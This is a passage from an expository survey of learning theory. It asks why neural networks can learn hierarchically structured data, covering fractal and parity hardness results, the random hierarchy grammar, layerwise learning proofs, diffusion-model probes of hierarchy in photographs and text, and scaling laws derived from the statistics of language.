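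Measuring the leap itself is much harder, partly because pixels depend strongly on each other. If a third bit $x_3$ always equals $x_1x_2$, then the label $x_1x_2$ can also be written as $x_3$, so the same target has order two in one description and order one in the other. For photographs, the expansion is not unique until someone chooses how to handle the dependences between pixels.

The choice of variables raises a similar problem even when the inputs are independent. With Gaussian inputs, $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2$ appears to have leap 1. In the rotated variables $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the same function is $\sqrt{2}\,u_1 + (u_1^2 - u_2^2)/2$. Its leap is now 2 because $u_2$ appears only squared. A fully connected network with random initial weights treats both sets of variables alike, so Abbe and colleagues take the largest leap over all rotations. Computing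 this maximum requires already knowing which directions in the input matter.

Estimating all the coefficients does not avoid this problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give about 4.8 billion terms that each combine three different values. With 60,000 images, each estimated coefficient would have a random error of about 0.004. Across billions of estimates, the largest errors would reach nearly 0.03, so real coefficients smaller than that would be hard to distinguish from noise. Text is no easier, because every possible word at every position would count as a variable.

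Even exact coefficients would not make the leap a reliable measure of difficulty, because it counts any nonzero term, however small. If the bits in the five-bit parity average 0.02 instead of 0.2, the leap is still 1, but the first-order coefficients are about 0.00000016. Detecting them would take tens of trillions of examples, far more than the same estimate gives for finding the parity on fair bits. Real labels probably contain at least a trace of almost every low-order term, so their leap would nearly always be 1. A useful measurement would have to include the size of the terms and the order in which a network could find them.

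Single pixels may also be the wrong variables for photographs, where the label depends more naturally on parts such as wheels or eyes. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to parts. One of their conditions for learning a layered target one level at a time is that the label correlates with lower-level parts, so that the lower layers can start learning before the higher ones have learned anything.

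## Hierarchy: when each level leaves a trace in the label

If a label depends on parts, and the parts depend on smaller parts, a network with several layers can compute the label one level at a time. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2017), in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, calculated how much this saves. They studied compositional functions, which combine many small functions of a few inputs each, for example

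$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = h_3\big(h_{21}(h_{11}(x_1,x_2),\,h_{12}(x_3,x_4)),\;h_{22}(h_{13}(x_5,x_6),\,h_{14}(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

Suppose the small functions have $r$ bounded derivatives and the network's output may be off by at most $\varepsilon$. With $n$ inputs, a deep network that follows the same tree needs on the order of $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ units, because the tree has $n-1$ small functions with two inputs each. A network with one hidden layer cannot use the tree, and for smooth functions of $n$ inputs in general it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n/r}$ units. With 128 inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the deep network needs about 1,270 units and the shallow one about $10^{64}$, ignoring constants.

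Mhaskar and colleagues stress that the saving depends on each function in the hierarchy having few inputs, and that some compositional functions, such as a plain sum, are no harder for shallow networks than for deep ones. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) goes further for ReLU networks, proving that at every depth, removing one layer can exponentially increase the number of units required.

All of this concerns only what networks can express. Mhaskar and colleagues treat the success of gradient descent as a separate question, and a hierarchical target is not enough to ensure it. They call multiplication the prototypical compositional function, but gradient descent fails to learn the parity of 128 bits, which consists of 127 multiplications arranged in a tree.

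### Fractals that deep networks can express but not learn

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied what hierarchical data need besides their hierarchy for gradient-based learning to succeed. They used fractals, which contain smaller copies of themselves. One example starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Each of $n$ steps removes the middle third of every remaining piece, which leaves an approximation of the Cantor set. Points that remain have the label $+1$, and points in the gaps have $-1$.

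A deep network can use the repetition by folding the left and right copies onto each other, so that the next layers process both at once. For 50 rounds of removal, 101 layers of 10 units are enough. A network with one hidden layer cannot fold the copies this way and would need about $10^{15}$ units. Its output as a function of $x$ consists of straight segments, at most one more than it has hidden units, and each of the $2^{50}$ remaining intervals needs its own segment.

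Whether gradient descent can find the deep solution depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. Let $C_j$ be the set that remains after $j$ rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz define the approximation curve $P(j)$ as the accuracy of labeling every point in $C_j$ as $+1$ and every other point as $-1$. The curve starts at $P(0) = 1/2$, because half of the examples are positive, and ends at $P(n) = 1$. It rises early if many negative examples lie in the large gaps, but stays at $1/2$ until the last round if they all lie in the smallest gaps.

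In the second case the gradient vanishes. The pieces of $C_{49}$ together cover only about two billionths of the original interval. A network with random initial weights bends at relatively few points, and these almost certainly miss all the pieces. Within each piece, the network's output and its gradient with respect to any weight are then linear in $x$. The positive examples fill the outer thirds of the piece and the negative ones the middle third, with equal total probability and the same average position. For any linear function $ax + b$, the two groups therefore cancel:

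$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(ax+b)\big] = 0.$$

With the loss used in this analysis, the initial gradient is exactly such an average. For the network of 101 layers with 10 units each, which can express the solution perfectly, the theorem implies that the initial gradient is zero with at least 99% probability. More generally, no weight's gradient exceeds $5\,(P(j) - \tfrac12)$ for a round $j$ that grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. The weights therefore receive no signal unless the coarse levels of the fractal predict the label.

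The example with 50 rounds is purely mathematical, because its smallest intervals are about $10^{-24}$ long, far too short for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. But experiments with five rounds of a two-dimensional version showed the same tendency. With 50,000 training examples, networks of depth five came close to zero error when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, and did much worse when most of them lay in the finest gaps. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the placement of the negative examples made no difference to wide networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that five rounds of this fractal produce too few pieces to make the problem hard.

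They conjectured more generally that if shallow networks can do no better than chance on some data, gradient descent fails on those data even with a deep network that could express the solution.

### How much a simple model must achieve

Two years later, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose three-layer networks cannot improve on the constant guess by more than $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial. Then $T$ steps of gradient descent on a deep network reduce its loss by at most a polynomial factor times $T^2/\alpha$, which is negligible for any feasible number of steps.

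Their example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ stripes with alternating labels, so $n = 20$ gives about a million stripes. A network with $n$ layers can compute the label, but gradient descent doesn't learn it.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs. It treats the number of inputs as a small constant, because the width of the three-layer networks in the comparison may be exponential in that number. It also assumes exact gradients and smooth activation functions. Malach and colleagues note that the failure comes from how rapidly these targets change with the input.

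A second result in the same paper covers many inputs. For a fixed input distribution, a statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn a family of targets at least weakly if and only if there is a fixed, polynomial-length list of features such that, for every target in the family, some weighted sum of the features predicts the label slightly better than chance. No such list exists for parities on fair bits. For learners of this kind, depth can turn a weak predictor into an accurate one, but only if a much simpler model can provide the weak predictor.

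A hierarchy can therefore explain successful learning only if a shallow model can beat chance and deeper layers can improve on it.

### A grammar with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces data that meet both requirements. Its random hierarchy model is a grammar that generates an input from its label. The grammar replaces the label with a string of $s$ symbols, replaces each of those with $s$ symbols of the next lower level, and continues for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ possible replacements, which the researchers draw at random once, before generating any data. Each time the grammar replaces a symbol, it samples one of that symbol's $m$ replacements with equal probability. Two different symbols never share a replacement, so the final string determines the label.

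Take eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight rules per symbol, strings of two and four levels. An input then has $2^4 = 16$ symbols. At each level there are 64 possible pairs, and the random rules divide them among the eight higher-level symbols, eight pairs for each. Generating an input takes $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ choices among eight rules, so each label has

$$8^{15} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13}$$

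possible inputs.

In this example, all $8^{16}$ strings of 16 symbols occur, so the data fill the whole input space. Changing one symbol can change the label, and the label depends on every position. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that three common explanations of learnability therefore do not apply to such data: that the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, that the target is smooth, and that the target depends on only a few directions in the input.

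### Recognising synonyms by counting

The eight pairs that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, since exchanging one for another never changes the label. A learner that could sort the 64 pairs into their eight groups could replace each pair with a single symbol, shortening the input from 16 symbols to eight. Repeating this three more times would yield the label.

The training data do not mark the groups, but they do contain a clue. Consider the first two symbols of the input. For each pair $\mu$, let

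$$q_\mu = \big(\mathbb{P}[\text{label} = 1 \mid \mu],\, \dots,\, \mathbb{P}[\text{label} = 8 \mid \mu]\big)$$

be the probabilities of the eight labels when the input starts with $\mu$. Synonyms have exactly the same $q_\mu$, because the label is connected to the pair only through the symbol that the pair replaced. Pairs that replace different symbols almost always have different probabilities, because random rules make a given symbol more common in some classes than in others. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs in each class.

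A rough estimate shows how many examples this takes. Within one class, there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ equally likely sequences of choices that lead from the label down to the first pair. They are spread over 64 pairs, so each pair gets about 64 of them, with random variation of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$, or one part in eight. The probability of a class given a pair thus typically differs from 12.5% by about 1.6 percentage points. With 4,096 training examples per class, each pair also appears about 64 times per class in the sample, and the sampling noise is one part in eight as well. Around this point the signal starts to stand out from the noise. In general, the requirement is

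$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples for $n_c$ classes. Here that is 32,768 examples in total, or about one in every 8.6 billion possible inputs.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers on grammars of many sizes. The number of examples the networks needed to reduce test error to a tenth of that of random guessing closely followed this formula. At the same number of examples, the networks' second layer stopped responding to exchanges of synonyms in the input. Fully connected networks with enough layers behaved similarly. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, although the published test covers only two-level grammars.

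A single step of gradient descent already does the counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only the first pair. If $N(\mu,c)$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ that start with $\mu$, and $N(\mu)$ is the number in all classes, the first step changes the response of hidden unit $h$ to $\mu$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{c} a_{h,c}\left(\frac{N(\mu,c)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\,\frac{N(\mu)}{P}\right),$$

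where $P$ is the number of training examples and the $a_{h,c}$ are random output weights. The bracket measures how much more often the pair appears in class $c$ than it would if it were equally common in every class. Given enough examples, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the unit's response to them changes by the same amount.

Gradient descent may not make the best use of these counts. A method that explicitly clusters pairs by all their class counts could find the synonyms with about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, which is about 11,600 here. Nobody had established whether ordinary training of a deep network needs as few.

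### The same grammar without the trace

To test whether correlation was responsible for the success, Cagnetta and colleagues removed it by choosing rules that made every string at every level and position equally common in all classes. The data had the same number of levels, symbols and rules per symbol as before, and the networks still had enough layers. With two or three levels, deep convolutional networks performed close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially when there were more than two symbols.

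With two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this modified grammar is the parity problem, so the experiment extends the earlier comparison between fair and biased bits to a much larger family of hierarchical data. It is also direct evidence that hierarchy does not help learning when the correlation between the levels and the label is removed.

In the circuits of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the correlation was assumed or came from biased or tailored inputs. In the random hierarchy model, it arises by chance from rules chosen without regard to learning, and removing it takes deliberate effort.

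### A proof for deep convolutional networks

The formula $n_c m^L$ is supported by a heuristic argument and experiments. Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network trained with gradient descent, one layer at a time, learns such grammars from roughly $m^L$ examples.

Training starts with the bottom layer, which passes the first pair of symbols through a fixed set of random functions and learns a linear map that predicts the label from the result. This is a standard regression problem with a single minimum, so gradient descent solves it reliably. The best prediction from one pair is $q_\mu$, the list of label probabilities, and the trained layer comes close to it. The same layer then processes the other pairs in the string, which produces a string half as long. The next layer trains on the first pair of this new string, and so on up to the label.

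The network never recovers the grammar's own symbols, but it can use $q_\mu$ in their place, because synonyms (pairs that replace the same symbol) have the same $q_\mu$ and other pairs have different ones.

Ren and colleagues summarise the argument in three conditions for learning a hierarchy layer by layer:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts.
- The signal from the label is clean, meaning that a lower layer does not try to fit patterns that belong to higher levels. In the grammar, this holds because the label is connected to the details of a pair only through the symbol above it.
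- The lower-level features are at least weakly identifiable, meaning that a layer which predicts the label as well as it can also produces features that the next layer can use. Here, pairs that are not synonyms must have noticeably different $q_\mu$.

The random functions keep errors from building up from layer to layer by mapping nearly equal inputs to nearly equal outputs and clearly different inputs to almost perpendicular ones. The accuracy that one layer needs therefore depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the next. The lowest level needs the most examples because its correlation with the label is the weakest, and each higher level needs about $m$ times fewer than the one below it. In the example with eight rules, the four levels need 4,096, 512, 64 and 8 examples, ignoring common factors, so the lowest level accounts for most of the total.

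Those common factors are large, and include the squares of the number of symbols and the number of rules, the string length and the number of levels. For the running example, these four factors alone raise the requirement from $m^L$ = 4,096 to about 134 million examples. As with the theorem on circuits, the result describes how the requirement grows, and experiments give a better idea of its size.

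Like the theorem on circuits, the proof assumes that the network's structure matches the grammar's exactly and that the layers train one after another. It also assumes that the random rules make each symbol equally common at the start of a string. Ren and colleagues verified their assumptions for random rules only when the number of rules, the number of symbols and the length of the strings grow slowly with the length of the input. They present the three conditions as sufficient for layerwise learning but do not claim they are necessary.

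### The missing lower bound for shallow networks

Ren and colleagues proved only half of the conjectured advantage of depth. The other half is that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$ examples, which in the running example is $8^{16}$, the total number of inputs. The June 2026 version of their paper supports this figure only with heuristics and experiments, and the claim appears to remain unproved for the random hierarchy model.

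The closest result is for a different family of targets. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep quadratic functions, which apply quadratic functions to the outputs of other quadratic functions over many levels. It proves that networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial width cannot approximate these functions, while networks whose depth grows logarithmically can learn them efficiently. The proof of learnability builds on the layer-by-layer argument that Ren and colleagues used. Depth can therefore determine whether learning is feasible on some hierarchical targets, but this has not yet been shown for the grammar.

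Such results are consistent with the finding that simple models must be able to beat chance. In the random hierarchy model, a shallow network can use a single pair to predict the label slightly better than chance. But it seems to need an enormous number of examples to combine many such clues into an accurate prediction.

Hierarchies can also help when there are no discrete symbols. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses targets on Gaussian inputs where the label depends on a few nonlinear features, and these depend on a limited set of input directions. Once the first layer has found these directions, the next searches a lower-dimensional space, and the paper describes depth as a filter that gradually reduces the problem's dimension. Its rigorous analysis covers only the shallowest such targets, and Ren and colleagues describe the guarantee for deeper ones as partial and conditional.

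### Labels for every level

All the results so far use one label per example, so the lowest level can learn only from whatever correlation with the label remains after the levels above it. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) gives the learner labels for the intermediate levels as well. For example, an image might be labeled "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels are signs of low-degree polynomials in the input, and every other label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in labels lower in the hierarchy.

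Daniely proved that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one, learn all the labels from a polynomial number of examples when trained one layer at a time. The algorithm does not use information about which label depends on which.

The parity of 128 fair bits shows how much the extra labels help. Suppose every example is labeled with all 127 products in the tree. The 64 products at the bottom each depend on two input bits, and every other product depends on two products from the level below. These products form a seven-level hierarchy, so the theorem applies and the full parity becomes learnable in polynomial time. Without the extra labels, the learner has only the final label, which is uncorrelated with every intermediate product. The same method works for any circuit of moderate size if every gate's output is a label, which is why Daniely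 can say that his hierarchies reach the limit of what is efficiently learnable.

The network needs more layers than the hierarchy has levels. When a layer first predicts a label correctly, its output may be 0.5 instead of 1, and labels at the next level might not be simple functions of such outputs. The proof therefore uses additional layers to move the outputs closer to the correct labels. These layers can do at least as well as the polynomial $1.5z - 0.5z^3$, up to a small error. Applying the polynomial three times raises 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

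The guarantee is again far from practical. With every hidden constant set to one, it would require more than $10^{22}$ examples for the 128-bit parity. Daniely acknowledges that these bounds are probably far from the best possible.

### Where intermediate labels could come from

One objection is that supplying all the intermediate labels removes most of the difficulty of learning. Daniely replies that human-made data contain plenty of such labels. People can't describe how they recognise a car, but they can point out wheels, windows and dark areas. He sees the internet as an enormous collection of labels, from very simple to very complex, and considers this part of the reason large language models succeed.

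He supports the reply with a simplified model of a teacher. The teacher's brain is a circuit of several layers with $d$ neurons each, and every neuron depends on a few neurons in the layer before it. The teacher is only vaguely aware of this circuit. Each label is a majority vote among $k$ randomly chosen neurons of one layer, some of them counted with the opposite sign. Daniely proved that with enough such labels, the data almost certainly have a learnable hierarchy. Each vote is slightly correlated with the state of every neuron in it, so adding up all the votes that involve one neuron, with the right signs, cancels out the influence of the others and reveals that neuron's state. The labels at the next level are then simple functions of these sums.

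But each label reveals little, and it takes many to reveal the whole circuit. For each layer, the number of labels must exceed $k^2 d$ times the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For layers of 100 neurons, votes among three, and all $2^{100}$ inputs, that is more than 60,000 labels per layer, or over 600 per neuron.

Daniely's theorem requires every example to come with all the labels that apply to it, which he calls extremely strong supervision. Ordinary image benchmarks provide much less. The networks of Zhang and colleagues learned CIFAR-10 from a single label per image, with no labels for wheels or windows, so a full set of intermediate labels cannot be necessary for learning from photographs. Daniely notes that other algorithms can learn his hierarchies from one applicable label per example, but whether gradient descent on neural networks can do so is an open problem. He also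 leaves it to future experiments to test whether real data with many labels have the hierarchical structure he describes.

His argument is more plausible for text, where a model learns to predict every word and so has many different targets. Something similar may hold for models trained without labels. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studied diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from examples. He found that they can learn hierarchical grammars from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the input length.

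### How quickly the trace fades

In each of these settings, learning depends on whether the lower levels correlate with something in the training signal. For the fractals, that something is the share of negative examples in the large gaps. For the grammar, it is the uneven use of symbols across classes, and for Daniely's hierarchies, it is the labels of the intermediate levels.

With a single label, the correlation weakens with each level, and the rate determines how deep a hierarchy can be and still be learned. The correlation shrinks by a third per level in the AND/OR circuits of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, and by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$ per level in the random hierarchy model. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse square of its size, so with $L$ levels it grows as $(9/4)^L$ for the circuits and $m^L$ for the random hierarchy model.

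Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of levels. They stay manageable because a tree over $d$ inputs with $s$ branches at each node has only $\log d / \log s$ levels. Substituting this for $L$ gives

$$m^L = d^{\,\log m/\log s},$$

which for $m = 8$ and $s = 2$ is $d^3$, or $16^3 = 4{,}096$. If the grammar instead added one symbol at a time, 16 symbols would take 15 levels. At the same rate of fading, a learner that starts from the lowest level would then need on the order of $8^{15}$ examples per class. Labels for every level remove this limit, because each level then has its own undiminished signal. That is how Daniely's theorem can cover hierarchies whose depth grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

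When all layers train together, a network does not have to learn from the bottom up. A part that predicts nothing on its own can become useful after the network has found another, as in the staircase targets. The proofs by Ren and colleagues and by Daniely do not cover this case because both analyze networks trained one layer at a time. The condition that Malach and colleagues proved necessary is only that some simple model can beat chance, which is weaker than requiring a trace at every level.

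## Evidence that images and text are hierarchical

The random hierarchy model is hierarchical by design, but whether photographs and text are hierarchical has to be tested. Linguists describe sentences as trees of phrases, and a leopard divides naturally into parts such as a head and paws, and the head into eyes and ears. Neither description measures how much of the data a hierarchy explains. One way to look for a hierarchy without knowing its parts is to corrupt an example, have a model reconstruct it, and compare the result with the original.

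### Adding noise to a photograph and removing it

Diffusion models generate new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used such a model to restore damaged photographs. They took an ImageNet photograph $x_0$, added noise for $t$ of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, and then ran the model backwards from there. The damaged image is

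$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one to almost zero as $t$ grows. Noise destroys information, so the restored image usually differs from the original. With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. With more noise, the leopard came back as a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or as a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

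To quantify this, Sclocchi and colleagues fed 10,000 photographs and their restored versions to a convolutional classifier and measured how similar the activations were at each layer. Early layers respond to small local features, and the last layer gives the class scores. The similarity of the class scores dropped sharply around $t = T/2$, while that of the early layers declined gradually. Before the drop, the class scores were more similar than the early layers, and after it they were less similar. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern.

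### What the grammar predicts

For the random hierarchy model, the best possible restoration can be calculated exactly with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. Take a grammar with 32 symbols at each level, eight rules per symbol and strings of two. Its rules use only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, a fraction $f = 1/4$. Let $p$ be the average probability that the algorithm gives to the correct symbol at one level. One level up, this probability is approximately

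$$p' = \frac{p^2 + \frac{7}{255}\,f\,(1-p^2)}{p^2 + f\,(1-p^2)}.$$

The term $p^2$ covers the case where both symbols of a pair are correct. The other terms cover wrong pairs that the rules allow. Of these, 7 in 255 are synonyms of the correct pair, so they still lead to the correct symbol.

After ten levels of this calculation, the class is 99% certain at the top if $p$ is 40% at the bottom. If $p$ is 20%, the probability of the correct class falls to 3%, which is chance level for 32 classes. The threshold between these outcomes is about 29%. Near it, a small increase in noise destroys the class, while the probabilities of the lowest symbols change smoothly. Some of those symbols survive and become part of an example from another class, like the leopard's spots on the butterfly.

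The transition occurs only if $sf < 1$, where $s$ is the length of the strings. The rules must exclude enough strings for an error to be detectable from the neighbouring symbols. In the earlier 16-symbol grammar, every string is possible, so $f = 1$ and errors spread all the way up, which shows that data can be hierarchical without producing a transition.

A sudden change of class can also occur without a hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions. The class again changed rather suddenly, at about $0.6\,T$, but similarity fell together in all layers and the curves did not cross. The crossing is therefore better evidence of hierarchy than the abrupt change.

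### Regions that change together

If a hidden part such as a head changes, everything that depends on it should change at the same time. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tested this on both text and images. For text, they worked with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They hid a random share $t/T$ of the tokens, had a diffusion model fill in the gaps, and set $\sigma_i = 1$ if token $i$ had changed and $-1$ if it had not. With $C_{ij}$ for the covariance of $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ over repeated restorations, averaged over passages, they computed

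$$\chi(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}(t)}{\sum_i C_{ii}(t)}.$$

This quantity equals one if tokens change independently and $k$ if they change together in blocks of $k$. In the grammar it should peak where the class is lost, because changes there reach the deepest hidden symbols.

| Data | Type of damage | Noise level at which changes are most correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Random hierarchy model, 512 symbols | Hidden symbols | about $0.3\,T$ |
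| Wikipedia text (WikiText2) | Hidden tokens | about $0.6\,T$ |
| ImageNet photographs | Gaussian noise | 0.6 to $0.7\,T$ |
| Gaussian random field | Gaussian noise | $T$ |

The text experiment used 300 passages of 128 tokens, with 50 restorations at each noise level. The distance over which changes were correlated peaked at seven to eight tokens, then shrank at higher noise levels. One passage described American soldiers under siege in the Korean War. With half of its tokens hidden, the restored version was still about a battle, but with 90% hidden, it described an excavation of a burial site.

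For images, Sclocchi and colleagues divided each photograph into 49 patches, used the pretrained network CLIP to compute features for each patch, and measured how far these features moved. The peak coincided with the change of class.

The last row of the table is a control without a hierarchy. It is a Gaussian random field, a random pattern whose values are correlated over long distances, as they are in photographs. Noise wipes out its fine detail first and its coarse structure last, so the regions that change together keep growing until nothing of the original is left. Long-range correlations alone therefore do not produce a peak at an intermediate noise level.

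The Gaussian mixture lacks spatial structure and the random field lacks classes, so a flat model with both would be a harder test. Broad patches of colour survive considerable noise and might keep a classifier's early-layer activations similar after the class has changed. Sclocchi and colleagues consider the coarse-to-fine account complementary to theirs, since it describes pixels while theirs describes parts of objects. The agreement with the grammar is also only qualitative, because the noise level at which the peak occurs depends on the number of symbols and rules, which nobody knows for photographs.

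### The probe is a trained network

*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) cites the noising experiments as showing that the structure a diffusion model recovers is hierarchical. The hierarchy could come from the data or the model. A perfect diffusion model would restore images according to the data distribution alone, whatever its design. Real models are imperfect, and the image model in the first study was a U-Net, which compresses an image in stages and then expands it again. Sclocchi and colleagues point out that this layout resembles the upward and downward passes of belief propagation on a tree. This similarity may help the U-Net learn hierarchical data, but it might also make its errors look hierarchical.

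The image experiments also depend on a second trained network, either a classifier or CLIP, to measure the changes. Sclocchi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a classifier's layers as a stand-in for the image's hierarchy, and they suggest replacing it with methods that explicitly divide images into parts. The text experiment is cleaner because token changes are directly visible without a second network, although it still relies on a diffusion model to fill the gaps.

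### How much text it takes to use a longer context

Another line of work starts from statistics that researchers can count in a text. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), by Cagnetta and Wyart, studies networks that predict the last symbol of a sequence from the preceding ones. In the random hierarchy model with $f < 1$, two symbols are more weakly correlated the higher up the tree their nearest common ancestor lies. Sampling noise in a finite training set hides the weaker correlations, so the network can use only nearby symbols when the training set is small, and more distant ones as it grows. The predicted thresholds for the grammar with 32 symbols and eight rules are as follows.

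| Preceding symbols the network can use | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 340 |
| 3 | about 22,000 |
| 7 | about 1.4 million |

The error of transformers fell in steps near these thresholds. In convolutional networks trained on a similar grammar, deeper hidden symbols also appeared in the internal layers at about the predicted sizes.

Real text has no such steps, but its correlations do weaken with distance. If they shrink as $n^{-\beta}$ at a distance of $n$, and the noise in a sample of size $P$ shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$, then correlations are detectable up to a distance

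$$n^*(P) \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and Wyart measured $\beta \approx 1.4$ between characters in Shakespeare's plays, so doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. They then trained transformers with context windows of different lengths. The training set size at which each network stopped improving grew with its window as the formula predicts, both for Shakespeare and for Wikipedia articles.

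### From correlations to a scaling law

The error of language models falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text, a regularity known as a scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the power from two measurable properties of the text. One is $\beta$. The other describes how quickly context reduces uncertainty. Let $H_n$ be the average uncertainty about the next token when the previous $n$ are known, and suppose that it approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$. A network that makes good use of the context up to $n^*(P)$, and none beyond, then has a loss of

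$$\mathcal{L}(P) - H_\infty \;\sim\; n^*(P)^{-\gamma} \;\sim\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ (decay of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| $\gamma$ (decay of uncertainty) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Excess loss left after ten times more text | 65% | 72% |

Transformers trained from scratch on the two collections improved at rates that agreed with these predictions within the estimated errors. The agreement is impressive because the formula has no adjustable parameters. Still, TinyStories consists of children's stories written by language models, so only WikiText is human writing. WikiText's correlations follow two different power laws, and the prediction uses the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. The experiments cover usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, far short of the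 100,000 or more that large models accept.

Counting is enough to find $\beta$, but there are far too many possible contexts to estimate $H_n$ that way, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent curves, as did a method that matches stretches of text instead of using a neural network, so $\gamma$ is probably a property of the text.

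The derivation does not involve a tree. For the grammar with 32 symbols and eight rules, where $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives an exponent of 1/3, the same as a calculation from the grammar's hidden symbols. But a source without a hierarchy could have the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Correlations in the Gaussian random field also decay as a power of distance. Cagnetta and colleagues mention work by Barkeshli and colleagues in which networks trained on random walks over graphs also improved according to power laws.

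The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, and hierarchy may matter for this assumption. A method that memorises whole contexts could not learn this quickly, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. On TinyStories, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. The text must therefore have some structure that lets a transformer avoid memorising every context. A tree of hidden symbols would be enough, but the measurement doesn't show that the structure is a tree.

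### Common and rare rules

Word frequencies in real text are very unequal, but the original random hierarchy model uses all rules equally often. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made the rules at one level of the grammar unequally likely, giving the $k$-th most common rule of each symbol a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$.

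For a classification task with two levels, 25 symbols, 25 rules per symbol and $a = 1$, with unequal frequencies at the bottom level, they estimate that a network needs about 1,000 examples to learn the most common rules and 100,000 to learn the tenth most common. With equal frequencies, it would learn all the rules at around 16,000 examples. The error therefore declines gradually when frequencies are unequal, rather than in a single steep drop. After 100,000 examples, the network would have learned the ten most common rules, which cover 96.5% of the pairs. If it must recognise both pairs of an input, it would still be wrong about 7% of the time.

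After an initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy, the error falls as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, and experiments with convolutional networks confirmed this. A model with no hierarchy, in which the learner only memorises features, has the same exponent, so the slope of a classification curve is poor evidence for hierarchy.

In next-symbol prediction, rare rules still took longer to learn, but the exponent stayed the same for every frequency distribution that Cagnetta and colleagues tried, including the extreme case of one rule per symbol at the bottom level. In the grammar, the exponent depends on how correlations weaken higher up the tree. This makes hierarchy a plausible explanation for the scaling laws of language models, though the experiments used only synthetic data.

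### Trees that real data do not follow

In the random hierarchy model, a given part always occupies the same positions. But in photographs, a face can fill the frame or a small corner of it, and another object may cover half the face. Sentences have branches of different lengths, and the meaning of a word can depend on text far outside its phrase. Cagnetta and Wyart note that grammars of this type describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages.

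*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) found that, on the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks that match the model's tree improve faster with more data than transformers do. Yet transformers dominate language modelling. One possible reason, among many, is that text has no fixed tree for a convolutional network to match.

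A network may not learn a hierarchical rule even when one fits the data. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which both a hierarchical and a flat rule fit the training text, and neither transformers nor older recurrent networks consistently learned the hierarchical one.

### Detecting a hierarchy and testing its effect

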